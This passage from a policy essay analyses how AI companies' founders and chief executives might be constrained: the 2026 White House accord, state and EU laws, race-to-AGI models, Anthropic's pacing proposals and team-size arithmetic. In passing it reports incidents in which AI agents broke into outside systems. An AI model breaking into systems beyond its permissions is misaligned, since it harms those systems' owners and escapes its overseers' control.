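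A company may also want rules that burden weaker rivals. An audit costing $20 million a year would take 0.03% of Anthropic's latest annualized revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a company that brings in $100 million a year. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against companies that use safety concerns to lobby for a "moat". SB 53 reduces this danger by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

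Controls on leaders would burden a different sort of rival, one whose founder controls the board. A rule that founders cannot replace the directors who oversee them would constrain Musk and Zuckerberg far more than Amodei, who already cannot replace most of Anthropic's directors. This gives Anthropic a competitive reason to support such a rule, and SpaceX and Meta a reason to oppose it. The rules a company supports for this reason can be strong, but they will mostly be ones that its own leaders already accept.

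### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed in place of its chief executive. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

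According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord has four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, and keep them from getting into technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator should check it as well. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure the company acts on them.

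The committee is the part most likely to constrain a leader. If the auditors report directly to it, a chief executive cannot soften their findings before the committee sees them. But the auditors' job is to examine the controls on models, so they could reasonably treat a founder's order to break into a senator's email as outside their work.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories said only that it might make sense "over time" to turn its terms into law, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Investors could still sue a company that falsely claimed to comply.

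The signatories' motives are hard to separate. They had little reason to fear a federal law that month, because Trump opposed one, but congressional elections were five weeks away and states were passing their own laws. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which would help them shape any later law. Business Standard notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so for now each company can choose its own. Crowell & Moring says the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

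Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai's firm, Schellman, provides accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from the minimum qualifications she proposes. Her financial interest is a better reason to doubt this remedy than to doubt her objection, which is a good one that anyone can check against the accord's short text. Accreditation would help keep out incompetent auditors, but an accredited firm that the chief executive hires and can replace still has a reason to please him.

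### Independent directors whom the founder elects

Directors can be independent of a company's managers but not of its founder. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director can generally count as independent if he has not recently worked for the company or received more than $120,000 a year from it, apart from his director's pay. Being the founder's friend or winning a seat with the founder's votes does not automatically disqualify him. Antonio Gracias's family and Elon Musk's went on holiday together while Gracias was Tesla's lead independent director. The judge who cancelled Musk's pay package in 2024 cited such ties as evidence that the board had not bargained with him at arm's length.

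If the signatories use the exchanges' definition of independence, Musk and Zuckerberg can each fill the accord's committee with directors who meet it, then replace any who become troublesome. Alphabet's committee could be properly independent of Pichai, because he cannot elect its members, but not of Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together can elect them.

Directors whom a founder can replace may still be able to expose him. A listed American company must report a director's departure within four business days, and if he resigned over a disagreement about its policies or practices, it must describe the disagreement. A committee member who learned that the founder had exempted himself from the logs could therefore resign over it, and the company would have to disclose the disagreement publicly. The threat of resignation might make the founder back down, but each director can use it only once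 and has to find out about the exemption first.

In 2017, Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani, who disagree about how much control founders should have, proposed a stronger remedy. Public investors would have a say in electing or keeping some of the independent directors at companies with a controlling shareholder. Israel already has a version of this. A controlling shareholder's votes there are generally not enough to elect the outside directors that the law requires. A committee of such directors at Meta would be much less beholden to Zuckerberg.

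### What the signatories have done since

Officials met representatives of all six companies on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the independent committee meet by then too. This is the loosest wording, and it applies to the part most likely to constrain leaders. That may not matter much, because a board committee is easier to set up than a monitoring system.

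OpenAI had a head start, since it already had a safety committee that could delay releases, and it signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Anthropic promised embedded evaluators more than two weeks before the accord, and plans to start keeping central records of its critical AI development by 1 January 2027. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, so the company could also form a committee whose members the founders did not choose. Google, Meta and SpaceX accepted the same deadlines, but each company's controlling shareholders will still decide who sits on the board that appoints its committee.

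Nvidia has no controlling shareholder, so Huang did not have the votes to stop the board from dismissing him. On 12 November he resigned as the directors reportedly prepared to remove him over his relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Five days later the board said it did not intend to bring him back, but by 23 November it had reinstated him after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

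Nvidia had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after the resignation, so the directors may have wanted him back anyway. Still, less than two months after signing an accord that relies on independent directors, the president lobbied a signatory's board to reverse its decision about its leader. A founder with friends in government could reasonably conclude that a committee's disapproval might not be final.

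### State and European rules

SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to treating leaders as a possible danger. Large developers must follow their published frameworks and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also give employees who work on such risks an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but may withhold a report from an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. Because withholding is optional, the law only partly closes a gap in Anthropic's own policy, which makes special provision for reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer but does not mention the chief executive.

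Most of SB 53 does not address misconduct by a company's leaders, however. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so one that a chief executive supervised would fall outside that part of the definition. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, about what Anthropic earns in eight minutes.

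According to Crowell & Moring, laws that California enacted in autumn 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors, which partly answers Desai's complaint. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual safety audits starting in 2028. Legally required audits are harder to cancel than voluntary ones, so an auditor who found an unexplained exemption one year could ask about it the next. But the auditor would first need to consider the founders' use of models part of the audit.

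New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act places these duties on the company rather than its executives, and it lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections.

The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, or 15 million euros if that is more. At its latest revenue pace, Anthropic could be fined up to about $2 billion.

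Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to make a board committee or similar body responsible for overseeing the most serious risks, and to have someone, such as an internal audit unit, check the company's work. They must also remind staff each year of their whistleblower protections. The chapter lists insiders among the threats to unreleased models and calls for background checks on people who have access to the weights. It does not single out executives, and a founder could pass a background check and still misuse a model. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of the code.

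US federal sentencing guidelines already give AI companies a financial reason to let their head of compliance report to the board without going through the chief executive, though it applies only if the company is convicted of a crime. The guidelines reduce the fine if the company had an effective compliance programme, but generally not if a senior executive took part in the crime. The company can still qualify if its head of compliance reports directly to the board or a board committee, the programme caught the crime before outsiders did, the company promptly told the authorities, and no compliance staff took part.

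### Federal investigators and the new Congress

The FTC has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects the agency to compel testimony from executives. That would expose leaders more directly than any state report, because they would have to answer questions themselves on subjects the agency chose.

The FTC has also imposed controls on a founder before. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, paid $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken an earlier privacy order. Under the new order, an independent nominating committee chose the members of a board privacy committee, and only a supermajority vote could remove them. Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, with civil and criminal penalties for false certification. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it did not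 hold him personally responsible for past conduct. Still, the order gave directors at a founder-controlled company more protection than the signatories of the accord have promised theirs. The FTC would need a similar case against an AI company to impose similar terms.

Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The main AI bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. That version would fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), published by Trahan's office. Licensed outside verifiers would assess the largest developers' governance as well as their models, and developers would have to report catastrophic risks from internal use.

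A verifier who examined a company's governance would have an obvious reason to ask who can overrule the safety staff. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the July bill, notes that the bill contained no protection for whistleblowers. An employee could lose her job for reporting a founder through the bill's confidential channel.

Trahan released an outline of a new version on 19 November, two weeks after the elections. It would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a report that the new version would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

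Another proposal could make leaders personally liable. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A leader who ordered engineers to stop logging his own account might well be disabling a safeguard. His liability would depend largely on whether the bill covered the person who gave the order as well as the person who carried it out.

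Some senators are already talking about leaders rather than models. Elizabeth Warren said Huang's actions showed "exactly why he cannot be trusted", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). But Trump can veto any of these bills. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need dozens of Republicans.

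### When waiting pays

A company that expects no federal law before the next president takes office in January 2029 can wait until 2028 to build its controls, when it will know more about what the law is likely to require. In the earlier formula, waiting reduces both the running cost *r* and the risk of building the wrong controls.

A bill that seems likely to become law can still fail. In early 2026, Utah legislators considered a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have let whistleblowers sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the White House then told the state Senate's Republican leader the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. A company that had rushed to comply would have spent money for nothing, at least for now.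 *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since unseated a state senator and plans to bring the bill back.

Fear of political retaliation can also make companies cautious. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military uses of its models in early 2026, the Department of War labelled it a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court. Leaders who watched this would hesitate to announce a control that seemed to defy the government or slow the race with China. But a low-profile rule requiring an outsider to read the founders' logs would do neither, so fear of retaliation is not a good reason to omit it.

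Political pressure may even give a leader a reason to accept limits. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that a negotiator is harder to push if he cannot concede on his own. A chief executive who needed the approval of two independent directors to give an official secret access to an unreleased model could refuse without appearing to defy anyone. This protection has limits, since officials can also press the directors, as they did at Nvidia.

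## The argument that competition rules out constraining leaders

A chief executive who accepts a control that no law requires limits himself but not his rivals. He can therefore argue that if he accepts it, someone less careful will win. This reason for refusing sounds better than a wish for unchecked power.

### The argument for companies and for countries

In its strongest form, the argument is that the first company whose AI can do its own research might improve its models faster than anyone could follow, and so keep its lead for good. Checks on its leaders take time, because somebody has to read a request before approving it. If rivals are close behind, a company that constrains its leaders will probably lose to one that doesn't. The leader who accepted the fewest limits would then control the most powerful AI.

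The danger of the technology does not obviously defeat this argument. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, competitors who fear coming second deploy "as if the risk were not there", however large the catastrophe they would all suffer. A company that expects a rival to release a dangerous system next month cannot prevent the disaster by waiting, so it would only lose the prize.

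Governments can reason in the same way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which disputes this view, describes its two priorities as avoiding rules or voluntary limits that slow a country's own AI development, and trying to slow its competitors' development. An American official who accepted both might oppose a two-person rule at OpenAI, believing it would help China. Amodei accepts part of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause in AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

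The company and country versions of the argument support different conclusions. If a control slows Anthropic and OpenAI overtakes it, Anthropic has lost but the United States has not. A law binding the leaders of every American company would not change any company's place among the others, so the company version is an argument for a common rule. Only the country version counts against such a law, and its strength depends on how close China is. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay. A control that delayed every American company by two days a year would use up about 1% of a six-month lead.

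### The 2013 race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known mathematical version of the argument. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

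A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between them. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. With *n* teams, it would have won anyway in one case in *n*, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if *μ*/(*en*) is above 1.

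When *μ* and the teams' enmity, *e*, are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the enmity between two teams fell to 0.5, both would choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, which is doubtful for controls on leaders. They also assume that a disaster is as bad for the team that caused it as for everyone else, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. But a leader who misuses AI for himself expects to gain from it, so the expected loss *ε*/*n* disappears for him and he would take no precautions. The model therefore probably overstates how much controls on leaders slow a company down and understates how much a dangerous leader would want to avoid them.

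### Whose victory counts

Suppose a control cuts a company's chance of leading the race from 50% to 48%, and the chance that its leader misuses AI after winning from 10% to 4%. For the public, a win without misuse is worth 100, a win followed by misuse is worth −500, and a rival's win counts as 0 for now. Without the control, an average win is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so the expected value is 0.5 × 40 = 20. With the control, an average win is worth 0.96 × 100 − 0.04 × 500 = 76, so the expected value is 0.48 × 76, or about 36. The public would want the control even if it cut the company's chance of leading to 27%.

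A leader who values every win at 100 calculates that the control would lower his expected value from 50 to 48, so he refuses it. Even an honest chief executive who is certain of his own good character would get the same result, because he would put the chance of misuse at zero with or without the control. He may forget that the control would also bind his successor.

One objection is that a rival's win might be far worse than nothing. In general, the control is worth having if *p′*(*v′* − *r*) > *p*(*v* − *r*), where *p* is the company's chance of leading, *v* is the average value of its win, *r* is the average value of a rival's win, and *p′* and *v′* are the values of *p* and *v* with the control. The table shows the public's gain or loss from the control if a rival without such a control wins whenever the company does not.

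| Rival's chance of misuse if it wins | Control cuts the chance of leading from 50% to 48% | Control cuts the chance of leading from 50% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +17 | +14 |
| 50% | +12 | −10 |
| 100% | +6 | −40 |

If the control lowers the company's chance of winning by two percentage points, the public gains even if the rival would certainly misuse a victory. If it lowers that chance by ten points, the public loses once the rival's chance of misuse exceeds about 34%. The competition argument therefore holds only if the control slows the company a lot and the rival is much more likely than the company to misuse a victory.

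The argument also gets stronger if misuse by a company's own leader would do little harm. A founder who digs up a senator's secrets does less damage than a foreign autocracy with a lasting lead in AI. If the harm to the public from misuse were 50 rather than 500, the control's benefit in the original example would shrink from 16 to less than 3. But anyone who argues this can't also claim that the winner will hold enormous and lasting power, because that power is what would make misuse by the winner so harmful. If an American founder beat China and then sold the army AI models secretly loyal to himself, Americans would have lost much of what they had been racing to protect.

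### How much speed a control costs

Many controls on leaders barely slow a company in the race with its competitors. A training run can continue while an outsider reads last month's log of the founder's prompts. Directors' power to dismiss a chief executive causes no delay unless they use it. Requiring a second approval to copy model weights adds a small delay to something that few people should do often. Reviewing every experiment would slow a company far more, which is why measurements of how long review takes matter.

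A founder could reply that rivals are so close that even small delays matter. Amodei has said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he called a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial", Freedom Bunker reports. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, so this is a good argument against a control that would hold up a model for weeks, but a weak one against having someone read logs, which need not delay a model.

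Secrecy is a better objection, because an outsider who can see what a founder does can also see how the company builds its models. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A company can deal with most of this risk by choosing the reviewer carefully and limiting what they see. A reviewer does not need to see a model's design to learn whether a founder has asked it to profile his critics.

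The small gaps between companies also cast some doubt on how much a company gains by leading. The lead has changed hands repeatedly, so being first has not yet brought a lasting advantage. This may change as AI does more of the research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI itself.

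### Whether rivals can trust each other

Companies might all prefer a slower race if each could be sure the others had slowed down too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the better of the firms' AI models is ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and a wider gap can make a disaster more likely.

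Both firms race if the danger is low enough. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and each firm holds back to protect its own profits. At levels in between, they might do either. This result is more hopeful than the one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, partly because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond, and they earn money throughout rather than competing for a single large prize.

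Restraint becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals see a new capability only when a firm deploys it. The longer deployment takes, the bigger the lead a firm can build by cheating before its rival reacts.

Controls on leaders could help here, although Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss them. Suppose Altman and Amodei both promised not to start a training run above a certain size before March. Each would have to trust the other not to order one secretly, and would have more reason to do so if every such run needed approval from a director the chief executive couldn't fire, and if an outsider could inspect the computing bills.

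Transparency can also make a race more dangerous. In the 2013 model, if the two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close may cut corners.

Anthropic has used a similar argument to justify secrecy. It redacted much of METR's November report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that explaining the acceleration of its AI development "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This worry is reasonable for training methods but hardly applies to who can overrule Amodei, since a rival could not learn from that how good his models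 are or how to copy them.

### Spending a lead on safety

Some people defend racing by arguing that the winner will have room to be careful. The 2013 model supports them up to a point. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, so between fully hostile teams a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3, and a lead of 1 gives complete safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm can likewise build a lead of a chosen size and then pause until its rival or safety research catches up.

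Anthropic has given up some of its lead this way, delaying the main training stage of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its makers intend). Its October prospectus had already described a delay of more than a month as protection against theft of the model's weights, which makes it less likely that the company simply missed its schedule, as sceptics on social media suggested. Amodei has also claimed that Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months by withholding its Mythos models, Freedom Bunker reports, citing Reuters.

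But a leader who can use his company's lead to work on safety can also use it for his own benefit. The further ahead the company is, the fewer people outside it have models good enough to catch him. A promise to be careful after winning is therefore much more credible if the company's directors can hold the chief executive to it. The company would have to set up that control during the race, because a leader who has already won has little reason to accept it.

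### Anthropic's pause pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to match more capable models with stronger safeguards, to hold back a model that was too risky until the safeguards were ready, and to define the next level of risk before reaching the current one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 without fully keeping the last promise. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had already defined capability thresholds for the next level. It had not published the detailed warning signs it originally promised.

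In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its unconditional pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The competition argument is fairly strong here, because a company that pauses alone for six months gives up a great deal and may not make the world any safer.

Anthropic makes a similar but much less convincing argument about restricting chief executives, which it recommends but says it cannot commit to doing alone. Making Amodei follow the same rules as his staff would probably slow Anthropic very little, and the company would get most of the benefit whether or not its rivals did the same, because it would be restraining its own leaders.

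### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for companies to slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up, and proposed three steps. First, each company would allow in embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

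Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators immediately but treated the pace of the race as a matter for joint action. This division closely fits the competition argument, since evaluators slow a company very little, while a slower pace makes it fall behind. He was cautious about cooperation with China and thought a broad slowdown or pause unlikely in the near future because it would be hard to verify and some country might cheat, according to *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

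CNA reports that by mid-October six METR employees had laptops and desks at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. According to Scripps News, METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

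Embedded evaluators can expose a leader's misconduct only if they see evidence of it. Anthropic has not specified whether METR can see the founders' use of models, and a risk assessment team would not normally need to. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's evaluators, like OpenAI's, have less access than the company promised. Each company also chooses its own evaluators, so a leader could pick a group that was unlikely to ask about him.

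Altman agreed with the call to slow down and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's version could make the risk from leaders worse than it would be with no slowdown. If research continues while releases stop, the gap widens between what a few people inside a company can use and what everyone else has. The exclusive-access route to power that Forethought describes depends on this gap.

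Others rejected the proposal. Mark Zuckerberg told the companies to police themselves without a cartel, Freedom Bunker reports. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Both governments treated the race as one between countries, and neither response addressed who controls the winning company.

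In his November sequel, Amodei proposed a law with risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a general pacing rule. The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has already adopted its own 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work. These measures restrict models and training runs much more than they restrict the people in charge. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off, an objection that also applies to chief executives.

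Amodei also thinks competition can spread good practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz finds the dynamic useful but suspects some recruits praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He adds that Anthropic also pulls rivals into a faster race to superintelligence. Recruits can only praise practices they know about, so a control on leaders would have to be public before it could spread this way.

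### "Who Can Say No?"

In *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a control that they say a company can adopt alone without slowing down. They ask every AI company to answer three questions publicly: who inside the company can stop a decision, and who is accountable for approving it; who outside the company checks the decision, and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

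To answer properly, a company must give a named person, a date and a number that somebody else can measure. It must also give an example of a stop that someone has used or tested, or admit that there isn't one. For instance, a company might publish that its head of security can block any copying of model weights, that only a committee of independent directors can overrule her, that the rule took effect on 1 March, and that she has blocked two of 40 requests. Readers would learn a lot about the chief executive's power but almost nothing about the company's technology.

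Rosenbacke and colleagues separate publication from two later stages. First, companies sign a contract that lets an outside supervisor stop certain actions, and then governments make the arrangement law. They accept that a binding stop would put the first company to adopt one at a disadvantage, so they want stops on training and release to take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, the way many treaties do.

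Their claim that publication doesn't slow companies down is mostly convincing for the list of who can stop what. It is less convincing for the part of the proposal in which companies would publish how long each model took to build and how long outsiders took to check it. Build times would give rivals some idea of a company's pace, and the research on information hazards suggests that rivals who learn they are close may race harder.

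Publication has other drawbacks, some of which Rosenbacke and colleagues admit. A spy or government official could use the list to identify people to pressure. A false entry could lead to a lawsuit. If customers and investors ignore the answers, the first company to publish gains nothing. Three of the authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they would benefit if companies adopted the idea.

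None of these burdens would give a rival the lead, so a founder cannot use competition as an excuse for refusing to publish the list. He may instead be reluctant to disclose what it shows. SpaceX and Meta would have to admit that nobody inside the company can stop Musk or Zuckerberg for long. Their investors already know this, and publishing it would not restrain either man. The list would be more informative at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose answers are harder to guess.

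## Small trusted teams and the cost of slower work

Even a company with no rivals would have some practical reason to resist controls on its leaders. An outsider who watches the founder could leak the company's secrets, and the founder has to wait for any colleague who must approve his requests.

### Why security experts want fewer insiders

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, including senior security staff at leading AI companies, for a 2024 report on protecting model weights. Anyone who steals the weights can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. The experts generally saw insiders as a serious risk, and RAND recommends reducing the number of people who can access the weights. Fewer insiders also means fewer logins for a spy to steal. Some experts insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low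 tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile.

Ideas are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND report, covers the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, so a company can keep them on a few guarded servers, but an important technique may fit into a few sentences that an employee can reveal at a party. The paper's main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing secrets among groups so that each person knows only what their job requires.

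Both reports are about theft, so they have little to say about a leader who turns a model against a senator without leaking anything.

### Secrecy in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". Most of the 100,000 or more people who worked for him did not know what they were helping to make. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, was more open. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought scientists would solve problems faster if they could discuss them, and he held regular talks for the scientific staff.

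At least four people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union, and one of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. This is weaker support for Groves than it seems, because Fuchs worked on the design himself and would have known much of what he gave away under any rule that let him do his job. The Soviet Union also had the most reason to recruit spies where the best secrets were. Another spy, George Koval, monitored radiation at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a job that gave him unusually wide access. A company that lets an inspector go everywhere takes a similar risk.

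Secrecy also made it harder to object. Most of Groves's workers could not oppose the bomb because they did not know they were building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and later wrote that he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing surrender terms. Oppenheimer discouraged its circulation at Los Alamos, Groves delayed it, and Truman probably never saw it. Groves and Oppenheimer were carrying out their government's policy rather than abusing their positions, but a leader with worse aims could use the same secrecy rules.

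### How team size affects leaks and objections

Suppose each person with access to a secret project has a 2% chance of leaking it and a 5% chance of objecting if the leader misuses it.

| People with access | Chance of at least one leak | Chance of at least one objector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 40% |
| 30 | 45% | 79% |
| 100 | 87% | 99% |

If each of *n* people has a chance *l* of leaking and a chance *o* of objecting, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *l*)ⁿ and the chance of at least one objection is 1 − (1 − *o*)ⁿ.

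On these numbers, the case for a small team is fairly strong, because leaks can happen at any time but an objector matters only if the leader does something wrong. If he has a 10% chance of attempting misuse, cutting the team from 100 people to ten raises the chance of unopposed misuse from almost zero to 6%. It also lowers the chance of a leak by almost 70 percentage points. The public would be better off with the small team unless unopposed misuse were more than roughly 12 times as harmful as a leak. Building a secret loyalty into a model that armies use would probably be that harmful, but a leader snooping on his ex-wife's emails would not.

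The calculation assumes that people act independently, which is doubtful. Suppose that at half of all companies the staff are too frightened to object, and that at the other half each person has a 10% chance of objecting. The average chance per person is still 5%, but the chance of at least one objector in a team of 100 falls from 99% to 50%, because a larger team doesn't help at a company where everyone is afraid. Leaks can be correlated too, for instance if everyone uses the same insecure phone app.

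The calculation also assumes that the leader doesn't choose the team for its loyalty. Suppose five of 100 candidates would object to misuse, and he recognises and rejects four of them. A team of ten drawn from the remaining 96 has only about a 10% chance of including the fifth, compared with a 40% chance of including at least one objector if the team is chosen at random from all 100. He might not have to admit what he was doing, because asking candidates whether they would ever disclose confidential information for reasons of conscience will screen out some objectors as well as some leakers.

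### Few people with access, others with the logs

A company can limit its secrets to a few people and still have someone monitor those people. Suppose ten people have access to an unreleased model, and independent directors appoint two others to read the logs of how they use it. Since their job is to look for misuse, each log reader might have a 50% chance of objecting to it. The chance that at least one person objects would then rise from 40% to 85%. Even if the readers were as likely as anyone else to leak, the chance of a leak would rise only from 18% to 22%. Reaching 85% with ordinary team members alone would take 37 of them and raise the chance of a leak to 53%.

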